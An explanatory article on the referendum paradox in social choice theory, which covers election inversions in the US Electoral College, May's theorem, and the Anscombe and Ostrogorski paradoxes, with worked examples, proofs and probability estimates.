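# The referendum paradox: when counting by group and counting everyone together give different winners

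## What does it mean for a pooled count and a unit-by-unit count to disagree?

The referendum paradox is a conflict between two ways of counting the same votes. One way adds up every vote in the country. The other finds the winner in each district, state or nation and then counts how many each side won. The side with the most votes can lose this second count. The US presidency and many national parliaments depend on the second kind of count. Scholars have studied the conflict under several names since the 1940s.

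Nine voters are enough for the two counts to disagree. In *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2011) divides them into three districts of three and has them choose between two candidates, D and R.

| District | Votes | District winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, R, D | R |
| 2 | R, R, D | R |
| 3 | D, D, D | D |
| Total | D 5, R 4 | R 2, D 1 |

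D has five of the nine votes, but R has two of the three districts, so R wins if districts decide the election. This happens even though the districts have equal size and weight, everybody voted, and no third candidate split the vote.

Each district in the example is a *unit*, a group whose votes officials count together first. The *pooled count* is a single tally of all nine votes, regardless of district. The *unit-first count* finds a result inside each district and then combines the three results. Any voting system that uses a unit-first count is a *two-tier system*. This one is also *winner-take-all*, meaning the side that wins a unit gets its whole weight. R's 2–1 win in the first district therefore counts as much as D's 3–0 win in the third. An *inversion* occurs when the winner of the pooled count loses the unit-first count.

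Units need not carry equal weight. A British constituency elects one member of parliament whatever its size, while American states had between 3 and 55 votes each in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, when Miller was writing. Equal units make the cleanest case, though, and the definition is easy to write down for them. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, take three states with *n* voters each and write *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ for the votes that candidate A receives in them. A wins the first two states and loses the country when

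*n*₁ > *n*/2,  *n*₂ > *n*/2,  and  *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ < 3*n*/2.

There are six patterns of this kind, because either candidate can win more states while losing the popular vote, and any of the three states can be the one that candidate loses. In Miller's example, R gets 2, 2 and 0 votes in the three states. R wins the first two states because 2 is more than half of a state's votes (1.5), but loses the popular vote because the total of 4 is less than half of all votes (4.5).

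The same thing happens with millions of people. Suppose three nations have equal populations, and 52%, 52% and 20% of their people support option X, while everyone else supports Y. X wins the count by nation, two to one. Because the populations are equal, X's overall support is the average of the three figures, (52 + 52 + 20) / 3, or 41.3%, so 58.7% of the people prefer Y. If each nation reported its percentage instead of its winner, the average of the three would be the pooled result, and Y would win. If the nations differed in size, the average would have to weight each one by its population.

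### Where the names come from

Public commentary usually calls the result a "wrong winner", a "reversal of winners" or a "divided verdict". Miller lists "representative inconsistency", "compound majority paradox" and "referendum paradox" as the academic terms. "Inversion" has also become common among economists. *Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2019) uses it for the four presidential races in which the popular-vote winner lost.

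Research on the subject is older than most of these labels. As far as Miller knows, the first theoretical work was the mathematician Kenneth May's 1948 paper *Probabilities of Certain Election Results*, in which May tried to calculate how often inversions should occur under a particular probability model. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had briefly mentioned the arithmetic in 1942.

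The term "referendum paradox" comes from the Finnish political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who approached the problem through consultative referendums. Many European countries hold these referendums, which advise parliament without binding it. In *Referendum Design*, Nurmi (1997) imagines a parliament of nine members, each elected by eleven voters. Party A has six members, and five of each member's supporters favour a proposal while six oppose it. Party B has the other three members, and all their supporters favour it. The proposal passes in a referendum with 63 of the 99 votes, but parliament rejects it by six to three if the members vote as most of their own supporters wish.

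Nurmi first called this the "paradox of representation". A year later, in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, Nurmi (1998) presented an almost identical example with 100 voters and described the "referendum paradox" as new to the literature. May had worked on the arithmetic fifty years earlier, but Nurmi added the referendum setting. In a presidential election the pooled count has no legal force, and people can treat it as a statistic. After a consultative referendum there are two official answers to the same question, each with a majority behind it. The units also differ, since each consists of a member's supporters and need not be a place.

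In the most lopsided of Nurmi's examples, 3 million voters elect 200 members. Each of 199 members has 7,501 supporters who oppose the proposal and 7,499 who favour it. All 15,000 supporters of the last member favour it. The proposal therefore has the support of 1,507,301 voters, a majority, but 199 members can vote it down and truthfully claim to represent most of their own supporters. Finland's constitution at the time allowed five-sixths of parliament to pass an urgent constitutional amendment, so a parliament like this one could have amended the constitution against the wishes of most voters. Nurmi recommended making referendums binding. *Are Referendums and Parliamentary Elections Reconcilable?* (2019) addresses the same conflict and proposes legal conditions on referendums that would prevent it.

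Writers use "compound majority paradox" in two senses. Feix and colleagues use it as another name for the referendum paradox. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses the plural for a family of paradoxes that also includes conflicts that arise when voters decide several issues at once.

### How it differs from Condorcet's paradox

The best-known paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the late eighteenth century, needs at least three options. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the options A, B and C as follows.

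| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred one of the others. A cycle requires at least three options, but an inversion can occur on a single yes-or-no question, which is why Nurmi treats the referendum paradox as unrelated to Condorcet's.

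Inversions are also much easier to spot than Condorcet cycles. A cycle can go unnoticed because most ballots ask only for a first choice, so the rest of each voter's ranking stays unknown. Finding an inversion requires only the vote totals for each unit, which election authorities normally publish. Miller accordingly calls inversions "readily apparent" and puts the word "paradoxical" in quotation marks. But they are this easy to spot only when both counts use the same ballots. When parliament decides a question without a referendum, the only evidence of what voters wanted may be an opinion poll.

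Another reason to study the conflict with only two options is that with three, the pooled winner itself can be in dispute. Nurmi gives an electorate in which 40% rank the options A, C, B, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. A has the most first choices, B beats A by 60 to 40 in a runoff between the top two, and C is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning it would beat either of the others head to head. If a unit-first count chose B here, a critic would first have to explain which pooled winner it should have chosen. Nurmi makes the same distinction in *Democratic Deficit and the Majority Rule*, arguing that with two alternatives and two levels of decision, the gap between representatives and voters amounts to the referendum paradox, while with three or more alternatives the will of the people may itself be ambiguous.

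### May's theorem

Kenneth May also gave a strong argument that the pooled majority is the right standard for choosing between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules for making this choice when each voter can back either option or be indifferent. Simple majority rule picks the option with more backers and declares a tie if the numbers are equal. May proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives for each condition a rule that violates only that condition, so none of the four is redundant.

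| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every possible set of ballots leads to exactly one result: x, y or a tie | Adopt both options when the numbers are equal |
| Anonymity | If two voters swap ballots, the result never changes | Count one particular voter's ballot twice |
| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, the result switches too | Require a two-thirds majority for x |
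| Positive responsiveness | If x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins | Require unanimity and call everything else a tie |

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the totals can matter. Suppose x and y have equal totals and the rule picks x. If every voter switched sides, neutrality would require y to win, but the totals would be the same as before, so x would have to win too, which is impossible. Equal totals must therefore produce a tie. If x then gains one more backer, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for x, and x still wins with any further backers. The same argument works for y.

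The theorem does not extend to three or more options. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes, pointed out that many methods then satisfy all of May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks, so another condition is needed to single out one rule. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, add the requirement that an option chosen from a long list must still be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. They find that only choosing the Condorcet winner meets all the conditions.

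Murakami (1966), in *Formal Structure of Majority Decision*, read May's conditions as a description of direct democracy and looked for the logic of a wider class of rules that includes representative systems. Fine (1972), in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives*, defined a representative rule as one that applies simple majority repeatedly, first to the voters' decisions and then to the results. Miller's three-district count fits that definition. Since its result can differ from simple majority, May's theorem implies that it breaks at least one of the four conditions.

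Unit-by-unit counts break the anonymity condition, under which swapping two voters' ballots cannot change the result. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) shows this with nine voters in three counties, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, so A wins by five votes to four and by two counties to one. Then voters 5 and 9 swap ballots. A still has five votes, but B now has two of the three votes in both the second and third counties, so B wins the county count. The votes after the swap match those in Miller's example, with A in place of D and B in place of R.

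Some voting systems, such as those used at shareholders' meetings, break anonymity on purpose by giving votes according to shares held. The three-county count breaks it even though every voter has one vote and every county has the same weight. If voters may abstain, a unit-first count can also fail positive responsiveness. Suppose D carries one district, R carries another and the third is tied, so the election is tied. Then one of R's voters in D's district switches to D. By May's condition, D should now win, but the switch only widens D's lead in a district D had already carried, so the election stays tied.

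The seriousness of losing anonymity depends on what the condition was meant to achieve. May thought anonymity was more usually called "equality", but Bartholdi and colleagues dispute that the two are the same. They propose a weaker test of equal treatment. For any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate must put the first in the second's place without changing the result, however people vote. Counties of equal size pass this test because voters 1 and 2 can trade places directly, and voters 1 and 4 can trade places if their whole counties do too. A dictatorship fails because putting anyone else in the dictator's place can change the outcome. All nine voters have the same role by this test, but five of them still lose to four because of how the voters are grouped into counties.

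## Why can the side with fewer votes win more units?

A party wins a unit-first count by carrying enough units, so extra votes help only if they carry more units. Miller (2011), in *Why the Electoral College is good for political science (and public choice)*, separates three reasons why the party with more votes may carry too few units. *Rounding effects* arise because each unit switches sides as a whole, so the count of units moves in jumps. *Apportionment effects* arise when a unit's weight does not match the number of people who vote there. *Distribution effects* arise when one side wins many units narrowly and the other wins a few by landslides.

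### Rounding effects and the inversion interval

Suppose three states of equal size and weight give candidate D 40.0%, 49.9% and 60.4% of their votes. D has 50.1% of the total vote but wins only the third state. If the shares were 40.0%, 50.1% and 59.6% instead, D would have 49.9% of the total vote and win two states. The system has no built-in lean towards either side. Whoever wins the middle state wins the election, and only by coincidence would D reach 50% in that state at exactly 50% of the total vote.

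*Uniform-swing analysis* measures how far a party's national vote share is from 50% when the deciding state tips. It shifts the actual result in every state by the same number of percentage points and recounts the electoral votes. Miller demonstrates it on the 1988 presidential election, which the Democrat Michael Dukakis lost to the Republican George H. W. Bush. All percentages are shares of the two-party vote, which leaves out minor candidates.

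1. Dukakis won 46.10% of the vote and carried states worth 112 electoral votes.
2. The closest state that Dukakis carried was Washington, with 50.81% of its vote and 10 electoral votes. A loss of 0.81 points everywhere would have cut the national share to 45.29%, tipped Washington to Bush and left Dukakis with 102 electoral votes.
3. The closest state that Dukakis lost was Illinois, with 48.95% and 24 electoral votes. A gain of 1.05 points everywhere would have raised the national share to 47.15% and the electoral votes to 136.
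4. Further gains tip more states. At exactly 50% of the national vote Dukakis has 252 electoral votes, still short of the 270 needed to win.
5. Slightly above 50% the total rises to 260. Only at about 50.08% does Michigan tip and make Dukakis president.

Dukakis would therefore have lost with anything from 50.00% to 50.08% of the vote. This range is the *inversion interval*, the pooled vote shares at which a side wins the most votes but still loses. The 1988 interval is the smallest that Miller found for any election. The 2016 interval was almost 20 times as wide, at 1.53 points (Miller 2021, *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*).

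The range of vote shares at which the side with more votes loses can lie on either side of 50%. In 2008 it ran from 49.14% to 50% for the Democratic share, so Barack Obama could have won with a minority of the vote. Miller (2010), in *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College*, puts the 2000 range at 50.00% to 50.27%. Al Gore's share, 50.267%, fell just inside it. Gore would have won if the range had been as small as it was in 1988.

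The width of the interval does not depend on how many electoral votes a candidate lacks at 50% of the popular vote. A candidate could be 50 electoral votes short at that point and the interval could still be tiny, because a slightly larger share of the popular vote might be enough to win California, which would supply all 50.

Real swings differ from state to state. In 1988, Michigan and Colorado, the two states closest to the tipping point, were only about 0.03 points apart, so with a slightly different pattern of state results, Dukakis could have been the one to win with fewer votes. Miller contrasts this with 1940, when the Democrats needed about 51.5% of the vote to win. Small changes in state results would not have removed the Republican advantage that year, so rounding cannot explain it.

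### Apportionment effects

Suppose three districts have equal populations and one electoral vote each. In each of the first two, 100 people vote and R wins by 60 to 40. In the third, 300 people vote and D wins by 180 to 120. D has 260 of the 500 votes, or 52%, but loses by two districts to one. Both candidates won their districts with 60% of the vote, so neither had a more efficient spread of support. If the districts had weights of 1, 1 and 3, in proportion to the votes cast, D would win by three to two.

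Miller calls a system with such weights *perfectly apportioned*. It is a benchmark for analysis, since officials could set the weights only after counting the votes. The Electoral College departs from it in several ways:

- Every state gets at least three electoral votes, however small it is.
- Electoral votes come in whole numbers.
- The census figures behind them are between two and ten years old on election day.
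- The figures count all residents, including children, non-citizens and people who stay at home.

Differences in how many people vote in each unit can matter a great deal. In 1916 Illinois had 29 electoral votes and New York had 45, but considerably more people voted in Illinois because women could vote there.

According to Miller, the most important apportionment effect in US history was the suppression of turnout in the South under the Jim Crow segregation laws, especially among Black Americans. The economist Michael Geruso explains in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that after the Civil War, Black Americans counted fully towards a state's electoral votes, but severe suppression kept many of them from voting. The people who did vote in those states therefore had more electoral votes per ballot.

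Mismatched weights help one party only if the over-weighted units lean towards it. If those units split evenly between the parties, the effects can cancel out.

### Distribution effects

An inversion can also occur when every unit has the same number of voters and the same weight, as the nine-voter example showed. Miller gives a more lopsided case with five districts of three voters each. One party wins the first two districts 3–0 and loses each of the other three 2–1. It has 9 of the 15 votes, or 60%, and still loses by three districts to two.

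The party with more votes loses because too many of its votes don't help it win districts. Each district has three voters, so two votes are enough to win it. The larger party wins two districts with three votes each, one more than it needs, and gets one vote in each of the three districts it loses, so five of its nine votes are wasted. The other party wins three districts with two votes each and wastes none of its six votes.

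### How few votes can win?

The same reasoning gives the smallest number of votes that can win. Let there be *k* units with *n* voters each, and let both numbers be odd so that ties cannot occur. A side needs (*k* + 1)/2 units and (*n* + 1)/2 votes in each, so it can win with

(*k* + 1)/2 × (*n* + 1)/2 = (*kn* + *k* + *n* + 1)/4 votes.

Dividing by the total number of votes, *kn*, gives a share of 1/4 + 1/(4*n*) + 1/(4*k*) + 1/(4*kn*). The last three terms shrink towards zero as the units become larger and more numerous, so the share approaches 1/4. A side can therefore win with just over 25% of the vote while its opponent has almost 75%. Miller calls this the 25%–75% rule.

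In *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, Böttcher and Kernell (2021) work out which grouping lets the smallest minority win when the total number of voters, *N*, is fixed. The minimum number of votes needed then depends only on *n* + *N*/*n*, the size of a unit plus the number of units. This sum is smallest when the two are equal, at the square root of *N*. With 729 voters, a side needs at least 244 votes to win if there are three units of 243, but only 196 if there are 27 units of 27.

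A third tier lowers the minimum again. Suppose voters choose the winner of each county, counties choose the winner of each state, and states choose the winner of the country. A side needs just over half the votes in just over half the counties in just over half the states, which is just over an eighth (12.5%) of all votes. The exact minimum has one more factor of the same kind, as these examples show.

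| Structure | Voters | Fewest votes that can win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of 3 voters | 9 | 4 | 44.4% |
| 101 units of 1,001 voters | 101,101 | 25,551 | 25.3% |
| 9 states of 9 counties of 9 voters | 729 | 125 | 17.1% |
| 101 states of 101 counties of 101 voters | 1,030,301 | 132,651 | 12.9% |

Adding more tiers lowers the minimum number of votes needed to win even further. Bartholdi and colleagues show that the minimum is smallest when every group splits into three at every level, so that a side needs to win only two of the three groups each time. With 729 voters there are six levels, so 2⁶ = 64 voters, or 8.8%, can win against everyone else. For *n* voters, the minimum is about *n* to the power of 0.63, which is a negligible share of a large electorate.

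These limits assume that each unit's weight matches its number of votes. If it doesn't, a side can win with a tiny share of the votes, even with only two tiers. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of three counties with equal weight and 1, 1 and 998 voters. The two voters in the small counties can outvote the other 998.

### Lincoln against a united opposition

The 1860 US election would have come closest to the 25%–75% pattern if Abraham Lincoln's opponents had united behind one candidate. Instead, northern and southern Democrats ran rival candidates, and another ran for the Constitutional Union Party, which was formed from the remains of the Whig Party in the South. Lincoln won with less than 40% of the vote.

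| Candidate | Party | Popular vote | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | Republican | 39.82% | 180 |
| Stephen Douglas | Northern Democratic | 29.46% | 12 |
| John Breckinridge | Southern Democratic | 18.09% | 72 |
| John Bell | Constitutional Union | 12.61% | 39 |

The split among Lincoln's opponents doesn't explain the Democrats' defeat, because in Miller's test Lincoln still wins when a single opponent gets all the votes of his three rivals. Miller also gives this opponent all of New Jersey's electoral votes, which Lincoln and Douglas had shared. Lincoln then trails by 39.82% to 60.16% in the popular vote but wins by 169 electoral votes to 134. He loses only 11 electoral votes, which come from New Jersey and from California and Oregon, the only states he had carried with less than half the vote.

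Opposing voters would probably not all have backed the same candidate, but assuming that they would favours the opposition, which still loses. To win, the opposition would have needed a uniform swing that raised its share to 61.26%, so the inversion interval was more than 11 points wide.

Lincoln's support was spread very efficiently. He carried most of the free states with no more than about 60% of the vote and won almost no votes in the slave states. To compare the parties' efficiency, Miller adjusts each election so that the states' weights match their votes and the deciding state is tied. A party's surplus is then its votes beyond half in the states it carries plus all its votes in the states it loses. In 1988 the two surpluses were almost equal, at 25.24% of all votes for the Republicans and 24.76% for the Democrats. In the 1860 scenario the Democrats' surplus was twice the Republicans'.

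Distribution effects produced the whole inversion in Lincoln's victory, because apportionment favoured the South and hence the losing side. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people, who could not vote, when allotting electoral votes. Southern states had smaller populations on average, so they gained more from the guaranteed minimum of electoral votes. They also restricted voting more tightly among free people, and turnout among their eligible voters was lower. As a result, Lincoln needed to carry states with almost 60% of the popular vote, when about 50% would have been enough under perfect apportionment. He carried states with about 67%. The interval would have been even wider if the weights had matched the votes.

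### Are small states or winner-take-all to blame?

Critics of the Electoral College often blame inversions on its bias towards small states. Each state gets one electoral vote for every seat it has in the House of Representatives and two more for its senators, whatever its population. Miller recounted past elections without the two extra votes. Gore would have won in 2000, with 225 of 436 electoral votes, and so would Samuel Tilden in 1876, with 150 of 293. But Grover Cleveland would still have lost in 1888 despite winning the popular vote, and there would have been a new inversion in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson, who won both counts, would have lost with 216 of 435 electoral votes.

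Geruso's research group at the University of Texas also found that removing these votes would not make inversions less likely. The researchers told the university magazine Life & Letters (2019) that removing them would replace likely inversions in the Republicans' favour with likely inversions in the Democrats' favour.

Even perfect apportionment would not have made inversions rarer. Miller finds that it would have corrected the 2000 result but created an inversion in 1916, and that it would have widened the inversion intervals on average, because apportionment and distribution effects have usually worked in opposite directions. For most of the period from 1908 to 1944, the Democrats won the South by huge margins on very low turnout. The huge margins wasted Democratic votes, but the low turnout gave each southern ballot more weight. Matching each state's electoral votes to the number of votes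 cast there would have removed the Democrats' advantage from low turnout but not their disadvantage from wasted votes.

Winner-take-all is a better explanation because distribution effects cannot occur without it, but apportionment effects can cause an inversion without it. Suppose each district in the earlier example with unequal turnout divides its single electoral vote in proportion to its ballots. R gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 electoral votes and D gets 1.4, so R still wins with 48% of the popular vote. The districts have equal populations, so a bias towards small units doesn't cause this inversion either.

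The same problem would have existed on a smaller scale in 2016 if every state had divided its electoral votes proportionally between the two main parties. Miller calculates that Hillary Clinton would have needed about 50.5% of the two-party vote to win a majority of the electoral votes. She had 51.1%, so she would have won. Inversions also occur in parliaments that use proportional representation. *Election Inversions under Proportional Representation* (Miller 2015) discusses Danish cases that the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard had identified, in which parties with a combined majority of the votes did not win a majority of the seats.

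Dividing each state's electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote would rule out inversions only if each state's share of electoral votes also exactly matched its share of the national popular vote. Miller points out that a system with both features would be essentially the same as a national popular vote.

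## How do the Anscombe and Ostrogorski paradoxes produce the same conflict across issues?

Inversions can also occur when one group of people votes on several issues. Each voter then corresponds to a district, and the voter's opinions to the votes inside it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the best-known case in her 1976 article *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will*, where she presented it as a difficulty for the legitimacy of majority rule. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three yes-or-no issues.

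| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the voter loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Yes wins every issue, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. Most voters therefore disagree with most of the majority's decisions, which is *Anscombe's paradox*. If the three decisions then went to a final vote as a package, and each voter supported it only if they agreed with more than half of it, the package would lose by three votes to two. The opposite package, No on everything, would win by the same margin.

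The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published a closely related paradox in the same year. They named it the *Ostrogorski paradox* after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued in 1902 that mixing issues together in a single contest causes many problems. In *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, Kelly (1989) presents it as an election between two candidates who take opposite positions on three issues. Kelly's five voters are the ones in the table with every answer reversed, so the same table can illustrate the paradox. Suppose the Yes Party supports Yes on all three issues and the No Party supports No. Voters 1, 2 and 3 agree with the No Party on two issues and vote for it, so it wins by three votes to two, even though most voters side with the Yes Party on every issue.

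### One table, two orders of counting

We can compare these paradoxes with the district examples by writing 1 where a voter agrees with the majority on an issue and 0 where the voter disagrees.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Majority in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority in the column | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

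Every column has more 1s than 0s, because a 1 marks the majority side. A row can still have more 0s than 1s, as three of the five do. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, calls the party that wins most issues the "direct outcome" and the party that most voters support the "representative outcome". The Ostrogorski paradox occurs when the two differ.

A pooled count of all 15 entries gives nine 1s and six 0s. Counting each voter as a winner-take-all unit instead gives three units to 0 and two to 1. These numbers match Miller's five-district example, with voters 4 and 5 as the two landslide districts. Those two voters agree with all three decisions, though agreeing with two would have been enough to satisfy them.

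Every case of Anscombe's paradox is therefore an inversion, as long as no issue ends in a tie. Some inversions don't qualify as Anscombe's paradox, though, because it requires a majority of 1s in every column, not just in the whole table. In Miller's nine-voter example, D had five of the nine votes. With three columns of three entries, the paradox would require at least two 1s in each column, or six altogether, so no arrangement of those votes produces it.

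Three voters can't produce the Anscombe paradox with any number of issues, *m*. Two of them would each have to agree with the majority on less than half the issues, which allows at most *m* − 1 agreements between them. The third voter can add at most *m*, for a total of at most 2*m* − 1. But each issue's majority needs at least two voters, so *m* issues require at least 2*m* agreements.

Two issues aren't enough either. A voter who loses on more than half of two issues loses on both, and most voters can't lose on both because the majority wins each issue.

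### When only one of the paradoxes occurs

The No Party in the example wins while holding the minority position on every issue. Gehrlein and Merlin call this a Strict Ostrogorski Paradox in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (2021). Mbih and Valeu use a looser definition in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité* (2016), which only requires the winning party to hold the minority position on most issues. They show that the looser paradox and Anscombe's can occur separately with two examples, each of which is a small change to the table of Yes and No answers.

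In one variant, voter 4 switches to No on issue 1. This makes the majority on that issue No, so the three decisions are No, Yes and Yes. The No Party still wins the election by three votes to two, although a majority rejects its position on each of two issues. This is an Ostrogorski paradox in the looser sense. But Anscombe's paradox has disappeared, because voter 1 now loses on all three issues and nobody else loses on more than one.

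In the other, everyone's answer to issue 2 is reversed, as if the question had been worded in the negative. Voters 1, 2 and 3 still lose on two issues each, so Anscombe's paradox remains. But the Yes Party now wins the election by four votes to one and holds the majority position on two issues, so there is no Ostrogorski paradox.

Anscombe's paradox compares voters with the majority's decisions, whereas the Ostrogorski paradox compares them with the platforms that parties happen to offer. Anscombe's paradox therefore doesn't depend on which answer the ballot calls Yes. Mbih and Valeu note that with an odd number of issues, the two paradoxes coincide whenever the majority accepts all the proposals or rejects them all.

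### The rule of three-fourths

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the share of voters on the winning side, averaged across all issues, is at least three-quarters.

The proof counts the 0s in the table. Let there be *n* voters and *m* issues, and so *nm* entries.

1. If the paradox occurs, more than *n*/2 voters each have 0s on more than *m*/2 issues.
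2. These voters alone have more than *n*/2 × *m*/2 = *nm*/4 zeros, so more than a quarter of all entries are 0s and less than three-quarters are 1s.
3. The share of 1s in a column is the share of voters on the winning side of that issue. All columns have the same length, so the share of 1s in the whole table is the average of these shares.
4. The average majority is therefore below three-quarters whenever the paradox occurs.

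The paradox needs just over half the voters to lose on just over half the issues, and multiplying those two halves gives about a quarter, as in the 25%–75% rule for districts. Suppose there are 101 voters and 101 issues, and 51 of the voters lose on 51 issues each while the other 50 never lose. The losing votes then number 2,601 out of 10,201, or 25.5%. If they are spread evenly over the issues, the average majority is 74.5% and the paradox still occurs, so the threshold for ruling it out can't be much lower than three-quarters.

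Because the rule uses an average, it can be satisfied even when a few votes are close, as with majorities of 100%, 75% and 51%. An average below three-quarters doesn't mean the paradox will occur, though. If three voters answer Yes to everything and two answer No to everything, the average is 60%, but three of the five voters agree with every decision.

Wagner (1984), in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, extended the rule to other proportions. If a share α of the voters lose on more than a share β of the issues, more than αβ of the entries are 0s. This cannot happen if the average majority across the issues is at least 1 − αβ. For example, if the average majority is two-thirds, then two-thirds of the voters cannot each lose on more than half of the issues.

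Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé found a different condition, based on how similar the voters are. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the issues (reported in Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023, *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*). Voters 1 and 2 in the example disagree on two issues out of three, so the example doesn't meet this condition.

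### Why the Ostrogorski paradox leads to a majority cycle

With only two parties, there can be no majority cycle. But three yes-or-no issues allow 2³ = 8 platforms, and a new party could adopt any of them. Rae and Daudt pointed out that new parties can create a cycle. Suppose a Mixed Party enters with No on issue 1 and Yes on issues 2 and 3.

- The No Party beats the Yes Party by three votes to two, as before.
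- The Yes Party beats the Mixed Party by three votes to two. They differ only on issue 1, where voters 1, 4 and 5 want Yes.
- The Mixed Party beats the No Party by two votes to one. They differ on issues 2 and 3, where voters 4 and 5 agree with the Mixed Party and voter 1 agrees with the No Party. Voters 2 and 3 agree with each party on one of these issues, so they abstain.

None of the five platforms outside the cycle can beat every other platform. Kelly proved this for every strict Ostrogorski paradox with three issues by working through the inequalities for all eight platforms, and conjectured that it also holds for larger odd numbers of issues.

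Baharav and colleagues use a short argument that settles the conjecture. If a platform goes against the majority on some issue, changing its position on that issue alone produces a platform that beats it, because voters comparing the two look only at the issue on which the platforms differ. A platform that goes against the majority on any issue therefore can't be a Condorcet winner. This leaves only the *issue-wise majority*, the set of decisions that separate majority votes on the issues would produce. In a strict Ostrogorski paradox, the issue-wise majority loses to its opposite, so there is no Condorcet winner.

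Baharav and colleagues define the Ostrogorski paradox still more broadly, as occurring whenever the platform that takes the majority position on every issue loses to at least one other platform. With an odd number of voters and equally important issues, this happens exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

Nurmi's distinction between the referendum paradox and Condorcet's paradox holds only for a single yes-or-no question. With several issues, parties can combine positions in new ways, as the Mixed Party does.

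### What separate votes leave out

Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, trace these conflicts to an unexpected loss of information. They use geometry to find every set of voter opinions that could have produced given results, whether people vote on initiatives separately or on a single bill that bundles them.

The totals for each issue don't record which answers came from the same person. In the five-voter example, Yes wins each issue by three votes to two. It would win by the same margin if voters 1, 4 and 5 answered Yes to everything and voters 2 and 3 answered No to everything, but then most voters would agree with every decision. The totals are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether most voters lost on most issues.

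A vote on the whole package loses different information. Voter 1 rejects the package because of issues 2 and 3, but the ballot only records a No. The package vote doesn't show that voter 1 supports the decision on issue 1, or that voters 4 and 5 support all three. The same loss occurs in winner-take-all districts. Saari and Sieberg give the same explanation for Simpson's paradox, in which a statistical pattern within each part of a group differs from the pattern in the whole group.

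### How likely are these paradoxes?

Researchers can rarely check real elections for Anscombe's paradox, because they would need to know how each person voted on every issue. Anscombe suggested studying votes in the English Parliament of the early eighteenth century, but researchers have mostly relied on probability models.

With three issues, there are eight possible combinations of answers. Two models of how voters are spread across them are common. Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently picks one of the eight at random. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the electorate among the eight is equally likely. The results for a very large electorate are as follows.

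| Event | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Most voters lose on most issues (Anscombe) | about 4.2% | 3.1% |
| The winning party holds the minority position on every issue (strict Ostrogorski) | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| The winning party holds the minority position on at least two issues (loose Ostrogorski) | 22.9% | 17.2% |

The Ostrogorski figures for impartial culture come from Gehrlein and Merlin, and all the figures for impartial anonymous culture come from Mbih and Valeu. The strict Ostrogorski paradox requires the majority's decisions to match one of the party platforms, either Yes on everything or No on everything, so it can occur with only two of the eight possible sets of decisions. Anscombe's paradox can occur with any of the eight and is equally likely with each, so it is four times as likely, which gives the 4.2% in the table.

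It also explains some apparently conflicting results. Kelly drew 100,000 random tables for each size of electorate and reported that the Ostrogorski paradox occurred in 1.5% of them with five voters and in 3.6% with 21 voters. The latter figure is already well above Gehrlein and Merlin's 1.0% for a very large electorate. But Kelly always gave one candidate the majority position on every issue and the other candidate the opposite positions. Mbih and Valeu suggest that Kelly actually measured the frequency of Anscombe's paradox.

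Gehrlein and Merlin also varied the share of voters who agree with one party on every issue. In a large electorate, the strict paradox has a probability of zero when this share is 0% or 100%. The probability peaks at 1.7% when the share is about 61%. With four issues and impartial culture, the probability is only about 0.05%.

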